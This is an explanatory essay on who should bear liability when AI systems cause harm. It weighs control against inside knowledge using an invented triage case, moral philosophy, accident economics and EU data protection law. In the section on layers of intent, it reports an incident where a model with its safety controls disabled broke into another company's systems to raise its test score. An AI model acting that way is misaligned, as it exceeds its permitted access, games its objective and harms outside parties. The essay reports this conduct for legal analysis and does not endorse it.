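# Should responsibility for AI model failures fall on whoever controls the system or whoever can see inside it?

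## What are control and inside knowledge of an AI system, and who has each?

Liability law determines who must compensate the victim, or answer to a regulator, when an AI system causes harm. Responsibility is harder to assign for AI than for most products because several organisations usually contribute to a single system, and none of them writes out the rules by which it works. An AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of data and stores them in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the program affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A company can therefore sell, adapt or run a model without being able to explain what it does.

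Responsibility for an AI failure can fall on the party that controlled the system, meaning the one that decided how to build, use, change or stop it. Or it can fall on the party that knew how the system would behave, or could have found out. When one manufacturer designs, tests and sells a machine, it is usually both parties, but with AI they are often different companies.

### From the developer to the injured person

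Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most firms that want to offer an AI product build on somebody else's model. The developer trains that model. A vendor, or a series of vendors, adapts it and builds a product on it. An organisation such as a bank or a hospital then uses the product, usually through an employee, the end user, who types the request and reads the answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a final party, the "recipient", who experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it.

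One company can fill several of these positions, and sources use different terms for them. In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is, roughly, whoever develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name, so both the developer and the vendor can be providers. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system in its professional work. Reed and colleagues, like much of the industry, call the vendor the deployer instead.

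General-purpose models in particular involve long chains of parties. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the work from data collection to model development is typically tightly integrated when an AI system does only one task. General-purpose AI involves more parties with more specialised roles, which disperses control and makes it less clear who is responsible.

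### A triage assistant

An invented case about emergency triage shows how the positions fit together. Triage means ranking patients by urgency when a hospital cannot see everyone at once. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that ranking a patient too low can delay recognition of a life-threatening illness, and that even trained nurses misjudge a substantial minority of cases. Researchers have tested language models on triage using simulated and selected cases. The models' agreement with human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

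Suppose a hospital brings such an assistant into its emergency department. A vendor sells the assistant under its own brand and built it on a general-purpose model from another company, the developer. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and the vendor's software sends each request there. The vendor wrote the model's standing instructions for sorting patients and tested the product on full case descriptions written by doctors. The hospital chose to use the assistant at the front desk, connected it to the patient records, and requires a nurse to confirm every ranking. Under its contract with the vendor, the developer deletes each request once the model has answered. The vendor and the hospital keep logs.

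One evening a 58-year-old woman arrives with nausea and an aching jaw. The waiting room is full, and the nurse types a very short note. The assistant ranks the patient as low priority, and the nurse confirms the ranking. The patient is having a heart attack, and she waits four hours. Prompt treatment would have prevented most of the permanent damage to her heart.

Investigators later run the same cases through the assistant with long and short notes, and find that the model underrates urgency when the note is short. Nobody in the chain had known this. The developer had tested the model on general medical questions but never on how it judged urgency. The vendor's test cases were all long. The hospital knew that its nurses write short notes on busy evenings, but did not know that length mattered. A month before the incident, the developer had also moved the service to a newer version of the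 model and sent the vendor a routine notice, but the vendor had not repeated its tests.

### Kinds of control

No single party in this story "controlled" the assistant, because control over an AI system comes apart into several powers.

Control over purpose is the power to decide what the system is for. The vendor chose triage as the product's function, the hospital chose to rely on it with real patients, and the developer made neither choice. Even this power is more limited with agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal without a person approving each step. Reed and colleagues point out that the user sets the goal while the system selects the means.

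Control over training determines what the model learns. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developer pre-trains the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers or by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A different company can do the fine-tuning, so two companies may each control part of the training.

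Whoever holds the weights can copy the model, run it anywhere and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. They usually control updates too, and they are not always the party that trained the model. A developer that hosts its model can correct a fault for every customer at once, but one that has published its weights can only offer a corrected version and cannot make anybody install it.

Deployment settings are the model's standing instructions, the documents and tools it can reach, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and any requirement that a person approve the result. In the triage case, the vendor controls some of these settings and the hospital controls the rest. Several parties can each have the power to shut the system down. The developer could cut off the vendor, the vendor could withdraw the product, and the hospital could go back to paper.

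### Kinds of information

Information about a system also comes in several kinds. The most internal kind is the weights and the activations, which are the values that pass through the network as it processes a particular input. Other kinds are the training data, test results, and logs of what users asked and what the system answered. The last kind is nontechnical knowledge of the setting where the system is used, such as how busy nurses write.

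Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigators by how much of an AI system they can examine. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model, and typically belongs to the model's owner. Grey-box access covers logs, instructions and connected documents, and is what a firm running another company's model usually has. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and is often all an outside regulator has. In their example, a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm can reconstruct the conversations and replay them against the parts it controls. Only the model's owner can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The regulator must infer the cause from outside, with less confidence.

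White-box access also has limits. Companies rarely store activations, so a developer that wants to study one bad answer must generally run the same input again on the same version of the model. In the triage case, the developer no longer has the input and would have to get it from the vendor or the hospital.

How much a developer can see of its customers' use depends largely on its contracts with them. When customers use OpenAI's models through its API, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an arrangement under which the company stores no customer data after the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. From 9 June 2026, however, organisations that had opted out of retention must turn it on to use Anthropic's Mythos-class models. A developer whose model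 is in demand can therefore refuse access to customers who won't let it see how they use the model.

Having a system's logs does not mean knowing the setting in which it is used. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is used in a particular product and workplace. According to Reed and colleagues, developers are aware of their models' limitations and known failure modes but not of how people will use them, while users understand their own use best but may not know about those failure modes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

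Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the parties often do not tell each other what they know. Commercial confidentiality keeps knowledge of risks inside each firm, a firm may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when choices that were each reasonable are combined. A buyer also has to know what to ask for. Public disclosure does not make up for this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data, computing power and use after release among the most opaque subjects. The index had changed its indicators and added companies in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The low average is stronger evidence of limited disclosure, although a developer may tell paying customers things that it does not publish.

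### Four common arrangements

Who has control and who has inside knowledge depends heavily on how the model reaches its users. The triage assistant uses a closed model through an interface. The hospital could instead have downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can obtain, and run it on its own machines. A third party might have fine-tuned a model on hospital records, using either a downloaded copy or the developer's hosted service. Or the developer might use the model only internally, to write code or do research.

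| | Closed model behind an interface | Open-weight model on the deployer's machines | Third party fine-tunes the model | Developer uses its own model internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | | | | |
| Purpose | Vendor and deployer | Deployer | Fine-tuner and deployer | Developer |
| Training | Developer | Developer, then anyone who retrains a copy | Developer, then fine-tuner | Developer |
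| Weights | Developer | Anyone with a copy | Fine-tuner if it has a copy, otherwise developer | Developer |
| Updates | Developer | Deployer | Whoever hosts the model | Developer |
| Deployment settings | Vendor and deployer, within the developer's limits | Deployer | Fine-tuner and deployer | Developer |
| Shutdown | Developer, vendor or deployer | Deployer, for its own copy | Host, or deployer for its own use | Developer |
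| **Information** | | | | |
| Weights and activations | Developer | Anyone with a copy | Fine-tuner if it has a copy, otherwise developer | Developer |
| Training data | Developer | Developer, unless published | Developer for the original data, fine-tuner for the additions | Developer |
| Test results | Developer for the model, vendor for the product | Developer for the release, deployer for its own tests | Each for its own version | Developer |
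| Usage logs | Vendor and deployer, and developer if the contract allows | Deployer | Deployer, and host if the contract allows | Developer |
| Knowledge of the setting | Deployer and end users | Deployer and end users | Deployer and end users | Developer |

The last column is the only one in which the same party, the company, has both full control and full information, and everyone else has less of both. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal systems often have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public ones, and that regulators cannot independently determine which systems exist or what they do. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues list information that outsiders would miss unless the developer reported it, including how long its models run without human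 steering and whether anybody has tried to defeat the safeguards.

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has the right to examine the weights, but probably has no one on staff who could do so. It also inherits any flaws the developer left in them. Even specialists using current methods can learn only a limited amount from a model's internal workings.

### Knowing, being able to look, and being expected to have looked

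A party may know of a danger, be able to inspect for it, or be fairly expected to have found it. A rule can assign responsibility based on any of these three conditions, or on control.

Under the control rule, responsibility falls on whoever decides how a system is built, used, changed or stopped, regardless of what they knew. Under the actual-knowledge rule, a party is responsible only for dangers it knew about, so nobody is responsible in the triage case, where nobody knew of the danger.

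The should-have-known rule extends responsibility to dangers that a reasonable inspection would have revealed. Lawyers often phrase this as what a party "knows or ought to know". Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that deployers already ought to know that AI agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions, because such incidents have been published. They hold that this is so even if nobody could have predicted exactly how the harm came about. They would say the same of company directors whose staff use AI agents without approval and without the directors' knowledge.

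The access rule places responsibility on whoever has the means to inspect a system, whether or not they used them. It can reach further than the should-have-known rule, because it applies even where a reasonable inspection would have found nothing. It can also miss parties that the should-have-known rule would cover, such as the vendor in the triage case, which never had the weights but could have exposed the problem by running a trial with short notes. Since nearly everyone in the chain can inspect something, an access rule needs a threshold for how much access is enough. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) comes close to supplying one, though it assigns risk-management tasks rather than liability. The tasks go to parties whose information or capability is sufficient for constructive action, or "substantially greater than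 others in the value chain".

### Strict liability, negligence and burden of proof

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault, so even a careful defendant may have to pay. A legislature could impose it on either the party in control or the party with access. Whether it should apply to those who deploy AI agents is "a live legal question", according to Blycha and colleagues.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts ask whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, and weigh the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. A defendant who took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, even if the injury was severe.

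The side with the burden of proof must convince the court, and it loses if the evidence is missing. The burden ordinarily rests on the person who claims compensation. The patient in the triage case can show how long she waited. If the hospital hands over its records, she can also show what the nurse typed and how the assistant ranked her. But the developer holds any evidence from inside the model.

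## Why should blame follow control, and why should it follow knowledge?

The control rule and the rules based on knowledge each build on half of an older idea about blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually accept two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition is about whether a person acted freely enough, and the knowledge condition is about whether the person was aware enough of the action and its consequences to answer for them. The law can require less, as strict liability does, but anyone who defends a liability rule still has to explain why one party should pay rather than another. Some defences appeal to these moral conditions, and others to the cost of preventing accidents.

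### The control and knowledge conditions

In the encyclopedia's example, John works at a fitness centre and presses a button on the wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If somebody had forced John's hand onto the button, he would fail the control condition. If he had believed the button was a light switch, he would fail the knowledge condition.

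Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen. Some think he is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that an event of exactly that kind could follow. Others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. In the AI triage case, everyone could foresee that a language model would sometimes make mistakes and that a mistaken ranking could injure a patient, but nobody knew that the model underrated urgency when the note was short. The developer, the vendor and the hospital therefore all knew enough to be blameworthy if general foresight is sufficient, but none of them did if blame requires specific foresight.

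The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that some philosophers treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition. A person who doesn't know what a button does can press it freely but cannot use it to control what happens. If that is right, a company that can switch a model on and off without understanding it has only a weak form of control.

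### When ignorance is no excuse

John's ignorance does not excuse him if it is his own fault. He may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what they do later is wrong. John is then to blame for the injury because he is to blame for the earlier act. In the triage case, the vendor's choice to test only long case descriptions may be a benighting act, because it kept the vendor ignorant of how the product would behave at a front desk.

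Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when such ignorance is culpable. Volitionists hold that people are culpable only if they knew they ought to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. If nobody at the vendor thought to try short notes, a volitionist would excuse the vendor, but an attributionist would blame it if the oversight came from a lack of moral concern.

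Volitionism leads to a regress. On this view, John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that this was wrong. If he did not know, whether he is to blame depends on some earlier act that left him ignorant, and the same question arises about that act. Applied consistently, this reasoning would excuse many people whom almost everyone considers blameworthy. Attributionists avoid the regress, but they have to identify a lack of concern, which is difficult in a person and harder in a company with thousands of employees.

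There is also disagreement about whether a person must have the danger consciously in mind when acting to be blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of that requirement object that it would let people escape blame by not thinking about what they were doing. The same objection applies to the actual-knowledge rule, which would let a firm avoid responsibility by never inspecting its model. The should-have-known rule avoids this problem because a court applying it does not need to establish what anyone was thinking.

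### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody who meets both conditions. His first premise is that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives on the basis of those facts. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, and so is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is responsible.

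Matthias's next premise is that no manual can specify what a learning machine will do, because the machine changes its own rules as it works. He imagines a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she or he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have found the error by inspection, because a neural network does not store what it has learned as a list of readable rules. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer or the operator would be unjust. He adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

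Victims can still be compensated despite the gap. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can spread the cost through taxes and insurance. But he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the legal gap look wider than it has to be. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable even for harm it could not have predicted.

His factual premises are also weaker for a product like the triage assistant than for his lift. The assistant's weights change when the developer installs a new version, so the vendor can test each version before it reaches patients. And as researchers get better at reading what a network has learned, a developer will find it harder to argue that it had no way of knowing.

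### Choosing to rely on an unpredictable system

One reply to Matthias is that choosing to deploy an unpredictable system is enough for responsibility. He nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the method is random and cannot blame the coin for the outcome.

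They also discuss a version of the reply for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They attribute it to Roorda, who argues that commanders remain in control of these weapons if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch. A commander who uses a weapon in conditions where it will not behave as intended is then to blame for that decision, even though nobody supervised the attack.

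This is the most direct moral support for the control rule, since it requires only a choice and an awareness that the outcome is uncertain. However, the odds of a coin toss are known. A hospital that buys a triage assistant knows that some rankings will be wrong, but it may not know how many, or for which patients. Without that information, it cannot judge whether the risk is reasonable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar objection to Roorda. Before launch, a commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the laws of war in that place, and the chance that the enemy could tamper with its software. Official procedures can require commanders to make these judgements, but that does not give them the ability to do so.

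### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own answer is a theory of "meaningful human control", a phrase they take from the debate over autonomous weapons. One of its two conditions, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Their example of a tracking failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The triage assistant fails in a similar way, because its rankings depend partly on the length of the note when they should depend on the patient's condition.

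The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The condition extends the ordinary view that drunk drivers are responsible for a crash, even if they were incapable of driving safely at the time, because they chose to drink beforehand.

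One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition, and this requirement is the part of the theory most relevant to AI supply chains. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so the condition isn't met and there is a responsibility gap. A developer and a hospital can easily end up in the same position.

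The theory is more useful as a guide to design than as a rule for compensation. When no one meets the tracing condition, the theory implies that the system was not under meaningful human control, but this does not settle who should pay the patient. Under the theory, though, users have a duty before the accident to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to build it so that users can check.

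### Moral crumple zones

Rules that assign blame to the human in control can assign it to the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot returned control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. News reports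 focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors.

Elish's second aviation point is that an autopilot meets the certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has not malfunctioned by that standard, so the only possible fault is the pilot's.

She finds a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been watching a video, so she may bear some blame. But Uber had decided to rely on a person to sit through long periods of automation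 and then react in an instant.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not the outcomes of lawsuits. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common crumple zones are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry. By then, investigators had blamed the manufacturer, and the technicians did not become scapegoats.

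The nurse is the obvious crumple zone in the triage case. She confirmed the ranking, so formally a human made the decision. But she had a full waiting room and no way of knowing about the fault, and people tend to go along with automated advice. If the control rule makes her responsible, that is a serious objection to it.

Defenders of the rule can reply that this objection applies only to nominal control. The nurse did not decide how the assistant was built, whether the hospital would use it or how much time she would have to check each ranking. If blame follows control over those decisions, it falls on the hospital, the vendor and the developer rather than on her. Elish's account of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant supports this reply. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but nothing in the control room directly showed the water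 level, which they needed to know. Elish points to the interface designers, the plant managers and the regulators, who had all shaped what the operators could see and do.

This is a good reply, but it makes the control rule depend more on knowledge than its definition suggests. The nurse's control was nominal partly because she lacked the information to use it. The hospital also lacked information about the model, so one could argue that it was a crumple zone too. But the hospital, unlike the nurse, could have run a trial, demanded test results, bought insurance or refused the product. Control at that level includes some power to obtain information, which makes it fairer to hold an organisation responsible for something it did not understand.

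### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic argument starts from prevention instead of blame. *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment* reports that economists asked only how best to compensate accident victims before the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase began publishing on the subject in the early 1960s. Calabresi looked for the liability rule that minimises the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

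Negligence law already contains a version of this calculation, the Learned Hand test, named after the American judge who formulated it. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the resulting loss, a defendant who omits the precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, show that the test can lead to wasteful spending on precautions. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule, a victim who was also negligent recovers nothing. The injurer can therefore skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend $50 or lose the case. If the victim takes the precaution, preventing the accident costs $45 more than necessary.

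Calabresi and Hirschoff propose a different test for strict liability. The court decides which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The court does not have to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. The party it chooses, the "cheapest cost avoider", pays even for accidents that were not worth preventing. Since that party bears both costs, it has a reason to balance them correctly.

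The test therefore combines information and control. A party can weigh the costs only if it knows about the danger or can easily find out, and it can act on the result only if it has the power to change the product or the way people use it. Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledge in a footnote that the party best placed to weigh the costs is not always the one best placed to act, and they write that the court then has to compare the parties' advantages.

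For example, suppose the fault in the triage assistant will cause €500,000 of harm over the life of the product. The developer can find the fault cheaply by examining the model but would have to retrain the model to remove it. The vendor would need an expensive series of trials to find the fault but could then correct it by changing the standing instructions.

| | Cost of finding the fault | Cost of correcting it | Cost of doing both alone |
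|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €20,000 | €400,000 | €420,000 |
| Vendor | €150,000 | €10,000 | €160,000 |

The cheapest solution, at €30,000, is for the developer to find the fault and the vendor to correct it. If the two could bargain at no cost, they would reach this solution whichever of them was liable, since the liable party would pay the other for its help. In practice, confidentiality and not knowing what to ask for often prevent such a bargain. If they cannot cooperate at all, it is better to make the vendor liable, because it can prevent the harm for €160,000, while the developer would need €420,000.

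If the vendor's trials would cost €600,000 instead, a liable vendor would save money by letting the accidents happen and paying for them, while a liable developer would still prevent them. Under this test, liability therefore falls on whichever party can obtain what it lacks more cheaply, whether that is control or information. A law that made developers share what they find could change the result by lowering the vendor's costs. Whether liability makes a firm look for faults is a separate question, which economists have modelled in detail.

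Fairness also needs separate treatment, because the cheapest cost avoider may have done nothing blameworthy. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss the distribution of losses apart from the efficiency of the test.

### Responsibility by layers of intent

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility along the supply chain instead of looking for one best party to bear it. The paper starts from the fact that machine learning needs a goal, so somebody has to choose an objective function before training begins. This function is the mathematical score that training pushes the model to improve, and choosing it is Layer 0. Layer 1 is training and alignment, and Layer 2 is deployment, including the model's standing instructions and safeguards. Layer 3 is the user's prompt, and Layer 4 is the continuing duty to watch for harm after deployment and correct it.

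Hilbert argues that the chain of human intention behind an output never breaks, because people make deliberate choices at every layer. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the shape of the die, and therefore the odds, but not how any one roll will land. A party's responsibility then depends on how specific its intention for the output was and on what it knew or should have known about the risks. A court would decide whether a choice was attributable to the party, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear.

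Hilbert applies this to a July 2026 incident in which an operator ran a model on a cybersecurity test with its safety controls disabled. The model broke into another company's systems to try to raise its score. Nobody had told it to, but Hilbert holds that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal increases the responsibility of whoever set the goal.

The argument doesn't fully answer Matthias. It shows that people made all the choices that led to the output, but Matthias can accept this, since his claim is that they could not foresee the result. Hilbert replies that they only have to foresee the category of harm, which brings back the dispute over John and the treadmill. The developer and the vendor could both have foreseen the category "a patient ranked too low", but perhaps neither could have foreseen the narrower category "a patient ranked too low because the note was short".

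Like the control rule, the proposal assigns responsibility to the people who made the decisions, and most of its layers correspond to powers over training, deployment and use. But the size of each party's share of responsibility also depends on what that party knew or should have known.

The emphasis on specific intention is a problem in the triage case. The nurse made the choice most closely tied to the output, since she typed the note about this patient, while the developer's choices were the most remote. If responsibility depended on specificity alone, she would bear more of it than the company that trained the model, which is another example of Elish's crumple zone. Hilbert's scheme protects her because she neither knew nor should have known about the fault. The control rule also protects her, because it treats her confirmation of the ranking as nominal.

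Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, accepts that victims will struggle to prove which design choice in an opaque model injured them. He recommends a rebuttable presumption of defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The triage patient could bring her claim without seeing the model's weights, and a developer that had never examined them would have less evidence for its defense.

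## Who answers under European data protection law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, assigns responsibility mainly to whoever controls the processing of personal data. Processing includes collecting, storing, sending or analysing information about an identifiable person, so the GDPR covers an AI system that ranks a patient from a nurse's note. The responsible party is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to process the data. An organisation can be a controller without seeing any of the data or understanding the system that handles them.

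### Deciding why and how

Under Article 4(7), the controller is whoever, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of the processing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains this test in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The purposes are why the data is processed, and the means are how. A controller must decide both, but it can leave practical details to a "processor", a separate party that handles the data on its behalf.

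The EDPB distinguishes essential from non-essential means of processing personal data. Only the controller may decide the essential means, such as which data to process, whose data they are, how long to keep them and who may have access. A processor may decide non-essential means, such as the software and the detailed security measures. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employer tells a payroll company whom to pay, how much and by what date. The employer is the controller, even though the payroll company picks its own software.

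This distinction suits payroll better than AI, because competent payroll programs calculate the same salaries from the same instructions, while two language models can rank the same patient differently. If choosing a model counts only as choosing software, the vendor in the triage case could make that choice without becoming a controller, even though few decisions matter more to the patient. But the EDPB adds that the controller must be fully informed about the means, so the hospital should at least know which model it relies on.

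Authorities and courts apply the test to the facts, so a company that in practice decides why and how to process data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. A company can also be a controller when it has little power to negotiate. The EDPB describes a company that stores its customers' data with a large cloud provider on "take it or leave it" terms. The company is still the controller because it decided to use the service for its own purposes.

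The hospital is therefore probably the controller in the triage case. It decided to rank patients with the assistant and connected it to their records. It had no say in how the developer trained the model, but that does not change its role. *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how much influence technology providers exercise where there is a clear imbalance of power. In the final guidelines, the cloud provider remains a processor as long as it stores the data only for its customers. A supplier can become a controller if it has purposes of its own, but not through market power alone.

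### Controllers that never saw the data

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has held several times that a controller does not need access to the data. *Judgment in Case C-210/16* (2018), known as *Wirtschaftsakademie*, concerned a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them, on terms the company could not negotiate. A German data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page because nobody had told visitors about the data collection. The company argued that the authority should have acted against Facebook instead. The Court held that the company was a controller alongside Facebook because it had helped determine the processing by setting parameters such as its target audience.

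A month later, in the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-25/17* (2018), or *Jehovan todistajat*, the Court considered an organisation even less involved in the details. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, including their religious beliefs and family circumstances, without those people's knowledge or consent. The members decided what to write down, while the community organised the preaching and allocated areas to them. The Court held that the community could be a controller jointly with its members, even if it had no access to the notes and had given no written instructions about them. The Court did note that the community knew in general terms that its members were processing data, but this is much less than knowing what any particular member had recorded.

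The third case, *IAB Europe*, concerned an association of digital advertising businesses that had written a framework for recording whether users consent to the use of their data. Its members stored each user's choices in a coded string of characters. According to the case record of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), *CJEU Case C-604/22 / Judgment* (2024), the Court held that such an association is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so helps determine the purposes and means. Again, the association does not need direct access to the data. The law firm Bristows links this conclusion to the association's promotion of trade in advertising space among its members and its power to suspend those that broke its rules.

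All three organisations lacked access, but each had some other power over the processing, by setting parameters, organising the people who collected the data or enforcing technical rules. The case law therefore does not make everyone connected with a system a controller. It also treats stages of processing separately. In *IAB Europe*, the association's responsibility did not automatically extend to what others later did with users' choices for targeted advertising. The EDPB describes a similar limit in *Fashion ID*, where an online shop embedded Facebook's Like button. The shop was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for operations it had no say in. By analogy, a hospital that sends patient notes to a developer may be responsible for sending them but not for everything the developer later does with them.

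A Lithuanian case is closer to the hospital's position. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21, 2023), a public health body had commissioned a Covid-19 app from a private company but never acquired it. The CJEU held that the health body could still be a controller if it had helped determine the purposes and means of the processing, unless it had expressly objected before the app was released to the public.

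### Processors and their own purposes

If the hospital is the controller, the vendor is probably its processor. The developer, which receives the requests from the vendor, is then a sub-processor.

Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" of compliance. The EDPB suggests looking at a processor's expertise, reliability and resources. A binding contract must require the processor to:

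- follow the controller's documented instructions and keep the data confidential and secure;
- help the controller with its own duties, including requests from the people whose data it processes;
- delete or return the data when the service ends;
- supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits.

A processor needs the controller's authorisation to bring in a sub-processor. It must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor, and it remains liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. In Opinion 22/2024, the EDPB added that controllers should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available. They must also check that each one offers sufficient guarantees, although the check can be lighter where the risk is low. The hospital is therefore responsible for checking the developer as well as the vendor.

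Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. If the developer kept the triage requests to train its next model, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would itself have to justify that use. Monitoring for misuse is a harder case. A developer that makes data retention a condition of using its model, as Anthropic does with its Mythos-class models, decides how long to keep the data, which the EDPB classes as an essential means of processing. The developer also has its own interest in detecting misuse. There is a good argument that this makes it a controller of the retained logs, though it could reply that it keeps them to provide a secure service to its customers.

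### Who pays compensation

Under Article 82, anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement of the GDPR has a right to compensation. The claimant must show an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the CJEU held that an infringement alone is not enough, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

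A controller involved in the processing is liable unless it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU explained in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21, 2023) that this liability depends on fault, but that the law presumes fault and the controller must disprove it. This is closer to negligence with a reversed burden of proof than to strict liability, and it means a controller cannot simply wait for the victim to find evidence of fault inside its systems.

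Processors have narrower liability. They are liable only if they have breached duties that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or have acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. A vendor that follows the hospital's instructions and keeps the data secure can therefore avoid liability under Article 82 even if its product ranks patients badly.

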